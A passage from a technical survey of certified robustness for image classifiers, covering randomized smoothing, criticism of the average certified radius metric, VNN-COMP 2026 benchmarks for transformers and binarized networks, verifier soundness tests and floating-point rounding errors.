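The barriers also assume that the certificate must hold for every classifier with the same votes. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, notes that the dimension bound applies when the proof uses no information beyond those votes. In the one-dimensional example above, class A got 54% of the votes at 0 with σ = 1, and the worst case consistent with that vote is a flat boundary at distance 0.1. With σ = 2, a classifier with that boundary would give A only 52%, but the actual classifier gives A 76%. The second vote therefore rules out the worst case, so a certificate that uses both votes can be larger.

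Double sampling randomized smoothing, which the survey names as a possible answer to the dimension problem, follows this idea. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) examines the certification process theoretically. It says the barrier results suggest that smoothing is "doomed" in high dimension, and looks for ways around them.

The other main approach is to reduce the dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an ℓ2 radius for the original image. Like the averaging construction, this relies on neighbouring pixels carrying much of the same information. The method is unrelated to the 2025 method with a similar name.

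### Average certified radius

Many papers condense certified accuracies at different radii into one number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using it. They found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the network for smoothing and claimed the best results. Seven based that claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

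They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any ACR, given enough samples. Its votes are unanimous, so its radius on the images it happens to get right is always at the cap. They compare it with a much better classifier on a test set of two equally common classes, with σ = 1:

| Samples | ACR, same answer every time | ACR, correct on every image with 90% of the votes |
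|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of samples grows, and beyond 200 the constant classifier stays ahead.

ACR also gives far more weight to gains on easy images than to gains on hard ones. With σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising another image's vote share from 0% to 76%, which corrects a wrong prediction, increases ACR by the same amount.

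To test whether this bias accounts for the progress in ACR, Sun and colleagues trained networks to exploit it. After a warm-up phase, they discarded the training images with low vote shares. Among the remaining images, they then sampled those with larger certified radii more often, and they searched for noise that could still fool the network on easy images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, where the CAT-RS method previously had the highest ACR.

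| Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a training method that ignored hard images produced the network with the highest average certified radius (ACR), although its natural accuracy was 9.4 points below that of plain training on noisy images. On ImageNet, the same method recovered between 85% and 97% of the ACR gains of earlier methods. Those earlier methods also favour easy images, but less strongly. In CAT-RS, the gradients from easy images are more than four times as large as those from hard ones, while in plain training they are less than half as large.

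The earlier progress was real despite the experiment's result. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 tripled, and the paper acknowledges such gains. But they came with lower certified accuracy at small radii, which ACR does not reveal.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If all methods use the same number of samples and failure probability, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all σ at each radius. If these settings vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares over the test images, estimated from about 100,000 samples per image. One network is better than another at every setting if more test images reach each vote share between 50% and 100%. Readers can also use this distribution to work out the radii for a different number of samples. Neither replacement measures how one deployed classifier performs across radii, so a single-σ curve is a useful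 addition.

### Why deterministic certificates need a separate ranking

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify an image that is not robust, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. They add that a smaller failure probability would require many more samples. By the formula for the cap, however, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed to keep the same cap. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely depends on the failure probability, though no number of samples can reduce that probability to zero.

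The difference in running time is a more serious obstacle to ranking smoothed classifiers and Lipschitz networks together. A Lipschitz network needs one evaluation for a prediction and its certificate, while a smoothed classifier needs perhaps 100 for a prediction and 10,000 to 100,000 for a certificate, and each evaluation often includes running a large denoiser. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, a single list would place the smoothed classifier of Lei and colleagues far ahead of the best Lipschitz network without showing that each of the smoothed classifier's certificates takes thousands of evaluations.

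An image can go uncertified for different reasons under randomized smoothing and under a Lipschitz certificate. With smoothing, the number of samples may cap the certified radius too low, the bound on the vote share may be too loose, or the certificate may assume a worse decision boundary than the classifier has. More samples can help with the first two problems but not the third, while more computation never helps a Lipschitz certificate. Smoothing also assumes exact Gaussian noise as well as exact arithmetic, and a computer can only approximate such noise.

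Two lists would help readers choose between the approaches for a given purpose. Each would give the norm, σ, number of samples, test images, training data and evaluations per prediction.

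## Vision transformers and binarized networks

Randomized smoothing works the same way for every architecture, but a deterministic verifier has to bound each operation inside the network. Researchers designed most of these verifiers for fixed weights followed by ReLUs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes two benchmarks that use other operations. One contains vision transformers, whose attention layers multiply uncertain values by each other. The other contains binarized networks, whose activations jump between −1 and 1.

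### What attention computes

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector called a token. Fixed linear maps then turn each token into a query q, a key k and a value v. With d numbers in each query, an attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

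a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ir), summed over all tokens r

output_i = Σ a_ij·v_j, summed over all tokens j

The second formula is called softmax. It makes the weights for each token positive and ensures that they add up to 1.

Perturbing an image changes the queries, keys and values together, so the first and third formulas multiply two uncertain numbers. In a convolutional ReLU network, one of the two factors is always a fixed weight.

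Perturbations also spread faster in transformers than in convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, a single pixel affects only nearby outputs. In a transformer, it changes the key of one token, and every other token's attention scores depend on that key, so all the tokens are uncertain after one attention layer.

### Bounding one product

Suppose that one entry of a query and one entry of a key both depend on a pixel change x between −0.5 and 0.5, with q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x. Their product is 1 − x², which lies between 0.75 and 1. A verifier can bound it in several ways:

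1. Interval arithmetic puts both q and k in [0.5, 1.5], so the product lies in [0.25, 2.25]. That range is eight times as wide as the true one.
2. Linear bounds use the fact that (q − 0.5)(k − 0.5) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives qk ≥ 0.5q + 0.5k − 0.25. Since q + k = 2, the lower bound is 0.75, which is exact. Similar inequalities give qk ≤ 1.25 − x and qk ≤ 1.25 + x, and their average gives an upper bound of 1.25.
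3. Splitting at x = 0 removes the remaining error. For x ≥ 0, q is at least 1 and k is at most 1, so (q − 1)(1 − k) cannot be negative. This gives qk ≤ q + k − 1 = 1. The other half works in the same way.

Interval bounds do badly because they ignore that q and k depend on the same pixel. Linear bounds capture this dependence, but at the midpoint of the two ranges, the upper and lower bounds still differ by half the product of the ranges' widths. Doubling the perturbation radius therefore roughly quadruples this gap, and each score sums d products with such a gap.

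One split made the product exact here, but one is rarely enough. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also starts from linear bounds on the query–key products, and it describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

### Bounding softmax

Softmax adds another source of error. If two tokens' scores both lie in [−0.5, 0.5], each softmax weight can lie anywhere between 0.269 and 0.731. If the margin is the first weight plus half the second, setting both weights to their minimum gives a lower bound of 0.403. But the weights must add up to 1, so when the first is 0.269, the second is 0.731, and the true minimum is 0.634.

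Verifiers such as CROWN first relax the map from scores to weights, then combine the weights with their effects on the margin. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) handles both steps at once and finds the exact minimum of the weighted average over all scores within their intervals. Raising one score always pulls the average towards that token's value, so at the minimum every score is at one end of its interval. The tokens with the lowest values have scores at the upper end, and the others have scores at the lower end. With 16 tokens, there are only 15 possible cut-offs between the two groups, so a verifier can check 15 combinations instead of 65,536.

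The result is exact for this step but not for the whole network. All the scores in one row use the same query and cannot vary independently, so the worst combination of scores may be one that no perturbed image produces.

### Branch and bound without ReLUs

Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes all its relaxation error, because the function is linear on either side. An exponential is curved everywhere, so every split leaves some error, and the verifier has to choose where to split as well as which neuron. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB for this, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN.

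GenBaB first tries ordinary linear bounds and starts splitting neurons only if those bounds fail. At each step, it reuses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the largest estimated improvement.

GenBaB takes its split points from a table prepared in advance. For each range a neuron might have, it searches for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split. For the exponential function on [0, 2], that area is 2.95 without a split. A split in the middle reduces it to 0.78, and the best split, at about 1.16, reduces it to 0.72. The table depends only on the network, so the same table works for all test images.

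Transformers and other complex networks can also use one value in several nonlinear operations. Splitting such a value tightens the bounds on all of them, so GenBaB adds up the areas for every operation that uses it. The gains depend on how curved the functions are. On a network with sine activations and four 100-neuron layers, Shi and colleagues raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

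### The transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team built the competition's transformer benchmark from this work. It contains two CIFAR-10 networks and uses a test radius of 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each attention layer has three heads, which are separate sets of queries, keys and values that work in parallel. The score counts in the table follow from the patch sizes and leave out any extra classification token.

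| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Attention scores in the whole network | 96 | 2,304 |
| Training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Natural accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

These transformers are very small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team also simplified them by replacing layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the current values, with batch normalisation, which divides by a fixed number at test time. This removes one more operation with two uncertain inputs.

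The two transformers are also weak classifiers. One of the competition's CNN7 networks has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, which is higher than either transformer's natural accuracy.

To select the test images, the team removed those on which an attack with 1,000 random starts succeeded and those that a basic CROWN-style method could easily verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network and set a time limit of 100 seconds per image. The number of proofs therefore measures only how well a verifier does on images that are hard for CROWN and probably robust, and should not be read as a certified accuracy.

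| Verifier | Instances reported as proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN left 77 instances undecided, although it proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. The type of operation and the choice of test images can affect how hard verification is much more than network size does.

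### ACT's 200 reported proofs

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported every instance as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. If all these proofs are valid, ACT is far ahead of every other tool on transformers, but the benchmark gives little evidence of whether they are. The competition treats a reported proof as wrong only if some tool finds a valid counterexample, and the selection had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. A program that printed "robust" for every instance would also have scored 200. The α,β-CROWN team warns in its description that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

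ACT took between 0.82 and 1.47 seconds on every transformer instance, excluding start-up time, while α,β-CROWN needed between 1.3 and about 70 seconds for the instances it proved. On a benchmark of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, ACT's times ranged from about 1 to 99 seconds. Its nearly constant times on the transformers suggest that it did about the same work for each image, with little or no splitting. This would require much tighter bounds than CROWN's, since the selection had removed images that CROWN could easily verify. Such bounds may exist, but the ACT team's description of its tool mentions no special method for attention.

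ACT was also much weaker than α,β-CROWN on large ReLU networks. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, it proved 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127. It solved none of the TinyImageNet, VGG-16 or certified CNN7 instances that its team entered.

ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Three came from the aircraft networks, and at least two of those were for rejected counterexamples, because ACT had already refuted all but one of the false properties. The other seven came from a benchmark that applies a learned distortion to MNIST digits. Eight of its 72 properties are false, and ACT correctly refuted one and was penalized on each of the rest. The competition counts false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so these totals do not show which kind of error ACT made.

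Some evidence also favours ACT. It received no penalty on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where other tools found 33 counterexamples. Its team says that it compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which can expose some errors. It is a newcomer, however, with no earlier record to examine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) do not list it among the tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

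The organisers of the 2026 competition list the result without comment. It is also possible that all 200 images are robust but some of ACT's proofs are invalid. A simple test would be to run ACT on the images that the α,β-CROWN team removed because attacks succeeded on them. If ACT reported any of those as proved, it would be unsound on these networks. Until someone runs this test, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure to compare a new method with. Vibecheck, which a different team developed, proved most of the same instances.

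### Sign activations

Binarized networks restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and 1. This makes them small and fast, which suits in-car devices with limited computing power and energy. Their activation is the sign function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones.

If a verifier can show that a neuron's input stays on one side of zero, the output is constant and causes no error. Otherwise the output may be either −1 or 1, however narrow the input range is. For inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation of a ReLU leaves a gap of 0.005 between its upper and lower bounds at zero. For the sign function the gap is 2, which is 400 times as large.

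These gaps add up quickly. Suppose the margin is the sum of 100 sign activations and equals 20 on the original image. Each unstable neuron that contributes 1 could contribute −1 after a perturbation, which lowers the bound by 2. Eleven such neurons lower it to −2, so the proof fails even if no perturbation flips all eleven at once. Splitting still works in principle, since a sign activation is constant on either side of zero, but many unstable neurons again create too many cases to check.

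Sign activations also make attacks harder. The sign function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. An attacker can treat the activation as a smooth function during the search, or search without gradients. Both are less reliable than following a true slope, so a failed attack on a binarized network is weaker evidence of robustness than one on a ReLU network.

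### The traffic-sign benchmark

Eraşcu and Postovan built the competition's benchmark of binarized networks from a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes. It has three networks with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. Two have some real-valued parameters and classify more than 95% of the German test images correctly. The third is fully binary and classifies 81.54% correctly. For each network, they chose three images at random and tested each at ℓ∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently measured in brightness steps. This gives 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

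α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any instance robust. That sounds like a complete failure of verification, but the 36 attackable instances have no valid proof to find. At most nine instances could be robust.

The nine undecided instances seem to be mainly those with the smallest radius. The results do not label the radii, but they list the instances in groups of five, and attacks generally take less time towards the end of each group. If each group runs from radius 1 to radius 15, the split is as follows:

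| Radius | Attackable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 27 | 0 |

Some of the undecided instances may be attackable too. α,β-CROWN found 34 of its counterexamples in under six seconds, but the other two took 246 and 316 seconds, so a longer or better search might find more. The benchmark's description also doesn't mention adversarial or certified training, so there is little reason to expect these networks to be robust at larger radii. At radius 1, the results are compatible with anything from none of the images being robust to most of them being robust.

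The benchmark currently measures mainly how well a tool can attack networks that lack useful gradients. No tool produced a valid proof in 2026, and a new certification method could prove at most nine of the 45 instances. False proofs are much easier to detect here than on the transformer benchmark, because a program that always printed "robust" would be wrong on at least 36 instances. ACT's team did not enter this benchmark.

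## Test instances whose answers are known in advance

On most image benchmarks, nobody knows whether an unresolved image is robust, so a false proof can go unnoticed. This makes ACT's 200 reported proofs on the transformer benchmark hard to judge.

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of the same benchmark. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Several groups have since built instances whose answers they know before running any verifier.

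### Hidden counterexamples

Most verifiers run an attack first and start on a proof only if it fails. An instance with an easy counterexample therefore never reaches the code that computes bounds. Zhou and colleagues wanted instances that are certainly not robust but that attacks do not expose. They built each network as follows:

1. Draw 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values each, and give each input one of two labels at random.
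2. For ten of the inputs, choose a random point near a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, with every value changed by 98% to 100% of the radius. This point is the planted counterexample.
3. Train the network on the sum of two losses. One makes the wrong class win at the planted points, and the other is adversarial training on all 20 inputs.
4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with projected gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. Keep only the planted counterexamples that no attack finds.

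The two losses conflict, because adversarial training tries to remove exactly the errors that the first loss creates. Two changes made the combination work. If x′ is a planted point, y the correct class and t the wrong one, the first loss is

max(0, s(x′, y) − s(x′, t) + 0.01)

The capped loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so enlarging the lead further does not reduce it. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the lead grows, so training with it makes the planted points easier to find. On four test networks, the capped loss left between 5.8 and 10 of the ten counterexamples hidden on average, compared with at most 1.2 without it.

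The other change was to run adversarial training on the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data, because training the network to resist the newest attack often made it vulnerable to earlier ones again. When Zhou and colleagues used only the newest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. They lie extremely close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. In one network with a radius of 0.5, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.00026.

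### Three verifiers with false proofs

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, on these instances with a limit of 100 seconds each. Multiplying their percentages by the number of instances per network gives the following counts.

| Verifier | False proofs | Instances it could process | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
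| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | tanh activations, transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer replaces each block of neighbouring values with their mean, and the library assumed that a block's width always equals the step to the next block. When the two differed, it silently returned wrong bounds. The developers have fixed the error. It also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence for a proof if they share code.

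The 2023 version of Marabou falsely proved 19 of the 20 transformer instances. Its developers suspect that its interaction with a commercial solver caused the errors, but the exact cause is unknown. Running ACT on those 20 instances would directly test ACT's transformer proofs.

Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence about a verifier than failing it, because the benchmark can miss large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the permitted perturbations and the intermediate bounds. On four small convolutional networks, they had to shrink them by 26% to 50% before the tools falsely verified any instance. Shrinking the permitted perturbations by just over 2% already excludes every planted counterexample, so the damaged verifiers were unsound long before the benchmark showed it, presumably because their bounds were still too loose for a proof.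 When they instead deleted some of the subproblems that branch and bound creates, the error showed only after they had deleted 38% to 45% of them.

### SoundnessBench in the competition

The competition adopted the idea with new networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a team that knew this could skip proof attempts on the benchmark without losing points. The 2026 version mixes instances that have counterexamples with instances that don't. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives the following results for its 60 instances.

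| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Five tools each proved 14 instances, presumably the same 14. As with ACT, the totals do not show whether NeuralSAT's eight penalties were for false proofs or rejected counterexamples.

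The counterexamples are no longer well hidden. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found 45, and Vibecheck found 39. On those instances, the benchmark tested their attacks rather than their proofs. CORA found none and still claimed no false proofs, which is a better test of its bounds, although it may have run out of time. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks against stronger attacks whenever verifiers start finding the hidden counterexamples.

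### Logical formulas as networks

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark takes its answers from logic. It starts from 100 random formulas, each a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". For half of the formulas, some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. For the other half, none does. Manino turns each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are the variables, with 0 for false and 1 for true. An encoding that fits the benchmark's description works like this:

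- For the clause "a or not b or c", one neuron computes ReLU(b − a − c). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in logic. For each variable x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up.

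The verifier has to prove that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 instances right. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 39 of the 50 proofs. ACT also found all 50 counterexamples but proved only one instance, so the benchmark hardly tested its proofs. The organisers judged the answers by the usual rules but say they will explore scoring against the known answers in future.

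### Harder versions of existing instances

ReluSplitter makes an existing instance harder without changing its answer. Li and Nguyen introduced it in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025). It rewrites the network so that stable neurons become unstable. Suppose that a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active. One possible rewriting uses the fact that

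ReLU(z) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z))

The two sides are equal for every z, but both inner neurons on the right are unstable. At z = 2 the result should be 2, while the triangle relaxation allows anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The verifier has to split a neuron to remove this error, which did not occur with the original network.

Unlike the other constructions, ReluSplitter also works on trained image classifiers. The new instance has the same answer as the original, so its answer is known only if the original's is. Even if neither answer is known, a verifier that proves one version and finds a valid counterexample for the other must have made a mistake. The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances based on older ones, including some for MNIST and CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all, while NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each.

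### Instances that are certainly robust

Counterexamples expose false proofs, but they don't measure how well a verifier proves true statements. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriStress-GT to test this. It is a set of nine recipes for generating robust instances, each with settings that make an instance harder to verify while keeping it robust.

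The "constant-on-box" recipe puts a small network in front of a large one. For each input value x, the small network computes

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

where the interval from α to β covers every permitted value of x. If the original value is 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, then α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 will do. Both ReLUs are zero for every permitted x, so the result is always t. The large network receives the same constants whatever the perturbation, and its scores cannot change. If the correct class is ahead at those constants, the instance is robust.

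Interval arithmetic finds this proof immediately because the interval for each value shrinks to the single number t. The recipe therefore mainly tests whether a tool can handle the size of the second network, which had up to 50 layers in the experiments.

The recipe called "mutually exclusive activation patterns" is much harder. It uses pairs of neurons with the inputs

z₁ = γ + v and z₂ = γ − v, where v = w · (x − x₀)

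Here x₀ is the original input, w is a vector of weights and γ is a small positive number. Since z₁ and z₂ always add up to 2γ, the larger one is at least γ, and the two neurons are never both inactive. Each pair outputs the larger of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). The score of the correct class is the smallest output of any pair, and all other scores are zero. The margin is therefore at least γ for every input.

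Suppose that γ = 0.1 and that v can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are then unstable, and a verifier's success depends on its bounds:

1. Interval arithmetic puts both ReLUs in [0, 1.1] and allows both to be zero at once. Its lower bound on the margin is 0, so it fails even with a single pair.
2. The triangle relaxation keeps the link between the two neurons and v. For a single pair, it gives the exact bound of 0.1.
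3. With two pairs, the network has to find the smaller of their outputs a and b, which it computes as a − ReLU(a − b). When a and b are both 0.1, the triangle relaxation allows this ReLU to be as high as 0.5. The bound drops to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the verifier has to start splitting.

Troxell and colleagues used up to 128 pairs.

### Results for five verifiers

The other recipes rely on different arguments. One uses an exact solver to find the smallest successful perturbation for a small network and sets the radius just below it. Another gives the rival classes convex scores, which are always highest at a corner of the perturbation set. The "paired channels" recipe is a convolutional version of the earlier toy margin, 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.2) − ReLU(s), that sums many such differences. A fourth uses layers that shrink every perturbation. The last three cover two types of attention and networks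 that compute polynomials.

The table gives the number of instances each verifier solved within 600 seconds. A dash means that the tool could not process the network.

| Recipe | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-on-box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Mutually exclusive activations | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Radius near the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
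| Convex rival scores | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Paired channels | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Shrinking layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |

No tool did best on every type of instance. PyRAT solved every instance with mutually exclusive activations, in 21 seconds on average, but none with polynomial networks. NeuralSAT did best on instances near the exact limit but solved fewer than half of those with mutually exclusive activations. All the tools ran without a graphics card, which probably held back α,β-CROWN, since its bound computations are designed for one.

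### The Difficulty Profile

A timeout does not show why an instance was hard. Troxell and colleagues therefore describe each instance by a Difficulty Profile, five numbers that anyone can compute without a verifier. The last column gives the values for the toy margin with s between −1 and 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Toy margin |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin found | Minimum over a sample of permitted inputs | 0.3 |
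| Interval gap | Smallest margin found minus the interval lower bound, divided by the size of that margin | 3.3 |
| Unstable fraction | Share of neurons whose input interval contains zero | 100% |
| Local complexity | Logarithm of the number of different gradients in the sample | 0.69 |
| Effective dimension | Average of (sum of absolute gradient entries)² ÷ (sum of their squares) | 0.1 |

The effective dimension is r when the margin depends equally on r inputs. The toy margin has one input, and its slope is non-zero on a tenth of that input's range, so its effective dimension is 0.1.

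The profile can separate cases that look alike in a list of timeouts. On an older benchmark of MNIST networks, the last 16 instances have interval gaps of at least 200,000, far more than the others, which suggests loose bounds. In oval21, a benchmark of trained convolutional networks, seven instances stand out for an effective dimension above 1,000, and at most two verifiers solved each of them. The instances with convex rival scores have almost no local complexity, but verifiers still slow down on them as the interval gap grows.

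These are correlations, and Troxell and colleagues chose the five numbers from more than twenty-five candidates, dropping many of the others because they tracked running times poorly. Someone who wants to show that a new method helps with loose bounds should check whether its extra proofs come from instances with large interval gaps.

### False counterexamples and a false proof

All 225 instances are meant to be robust, yet Marabou reported counterexamples for five of them, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance. Some occurred when the radius was 99.9% of the exact limit, which leaves a real adversarial example only 0.1% outside the perturbation set. A tool that allows small violations of the boundary can return that example.

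Some of the labels are less certain than the paper suggests. The exact limit comes from a numerical solver, which also has to round. For the polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched from 50 random starts for a point on the decision boundary and kept the instance if they found none. A failed search does not prove robustness, so those 22 instances are only probably robust.

Like the transformer benchmark, a set of robust instances cannot reveal false proofs, so the researchers added some instances with a radius just above the exact limit. These exposed a bug in an unnamed verifier. A network is not robust if any rival class can win, so the verifier checked the rivals one at a time, but it returned only the result for the last one. If the first rival could win and the last could not, it reported the network as robust. The bug occurred only with an optional exact-solver step, and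 the developers have since fixed it.

### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs can issue a proof that fails in practice. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision, a common format). Suppose the exact scores for "cat" and "dog" are 100.000003 and 100.000001. Single-precision numbers of this size are about 0.0000076 apart, so the computer stores both scores as 100 and the classes tie, even though the exact margin is positive.

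Larger margins can disappear if the network computes with very large numbers along the way. Take the margin

(100,000,000 + 0.3) − 100,000,000 − 0.1

The expression's exact value is 0.2. Near 100 million, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so the sum in brackets is rounded to 100,000,000 and the final result is −0.1, which gives the wrong class. If the program subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 0.2 and the right class. The same network can therefore give different answers on two computers that add in a different order.

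Trained classifiers rarely contain such extreme numbers, but rounding has still invalidated real proofs. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for a trained network on images that a complete verifier had declared robust. A year later, Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can use rounding to hide a backdoor from such a verifier. They could block this attack by changing the weights very slightly, but they expected similar attacks to be possible.

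A more general remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to add an allowance for the network's own rounding. The allowance has to cover the worst case. When a neuron adds up 3,072 products in single precision, the error can reach about 0.02% of the sum of their absolute values, although it is usually far smaller. Over many layers, these allowances can substantially lower certified accuracy. The small CIFAR-10 network in the first section lost more than eight points once its certificates accounted for rounding.

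The allowance must also match the hardware and software on which the network will run. Networks can be designed to detect the order or precision of the additions and change their predictions accordingly, and verifiers that are sound in theory have given wrong results for such networks.

Some verifiers write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Checking them guards against bugs in the search, and the competition's organisers would like to require it eventually. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing approach works only with a particular verifier. A checked proof about exact arithmetic also does not cover the rounding in the deployed network.

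Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness. Its theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images follow the same distribution, only shifted, which is not quite true in floating point. Adding noise to a pixel value of 0 keeps all the digits of the noise, while adding it to 0.8 rounds some of them away. A network could use those last digits to tell the two images apart, however strong the noise is. In 2022, Voráček and Hein constructed a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10.

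The remedy for smoothing requires much less computation. Voráček and Hein changed how the program draws its noise so that the guarantee holds in floating point. On the standard classifiers they tested, this took about as long as ordinary smoothing and gave matching certificates. There is therefore little reason to leave the problem unfixed in a new smoothing method.

### The competition's rule on tolerance

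Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the input enlarges the perturbation set. At radius 2/255, for example, a tolerance of 0.0001 adds about 1.3% to the radius. One tool could then prove the original property while another returned a counterexample from the enlarged set, and both would count as correct.

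In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the same software and judged the outputs as follows:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong.
- If the outputs come within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool gets full points, but proofs from other tools still stand.
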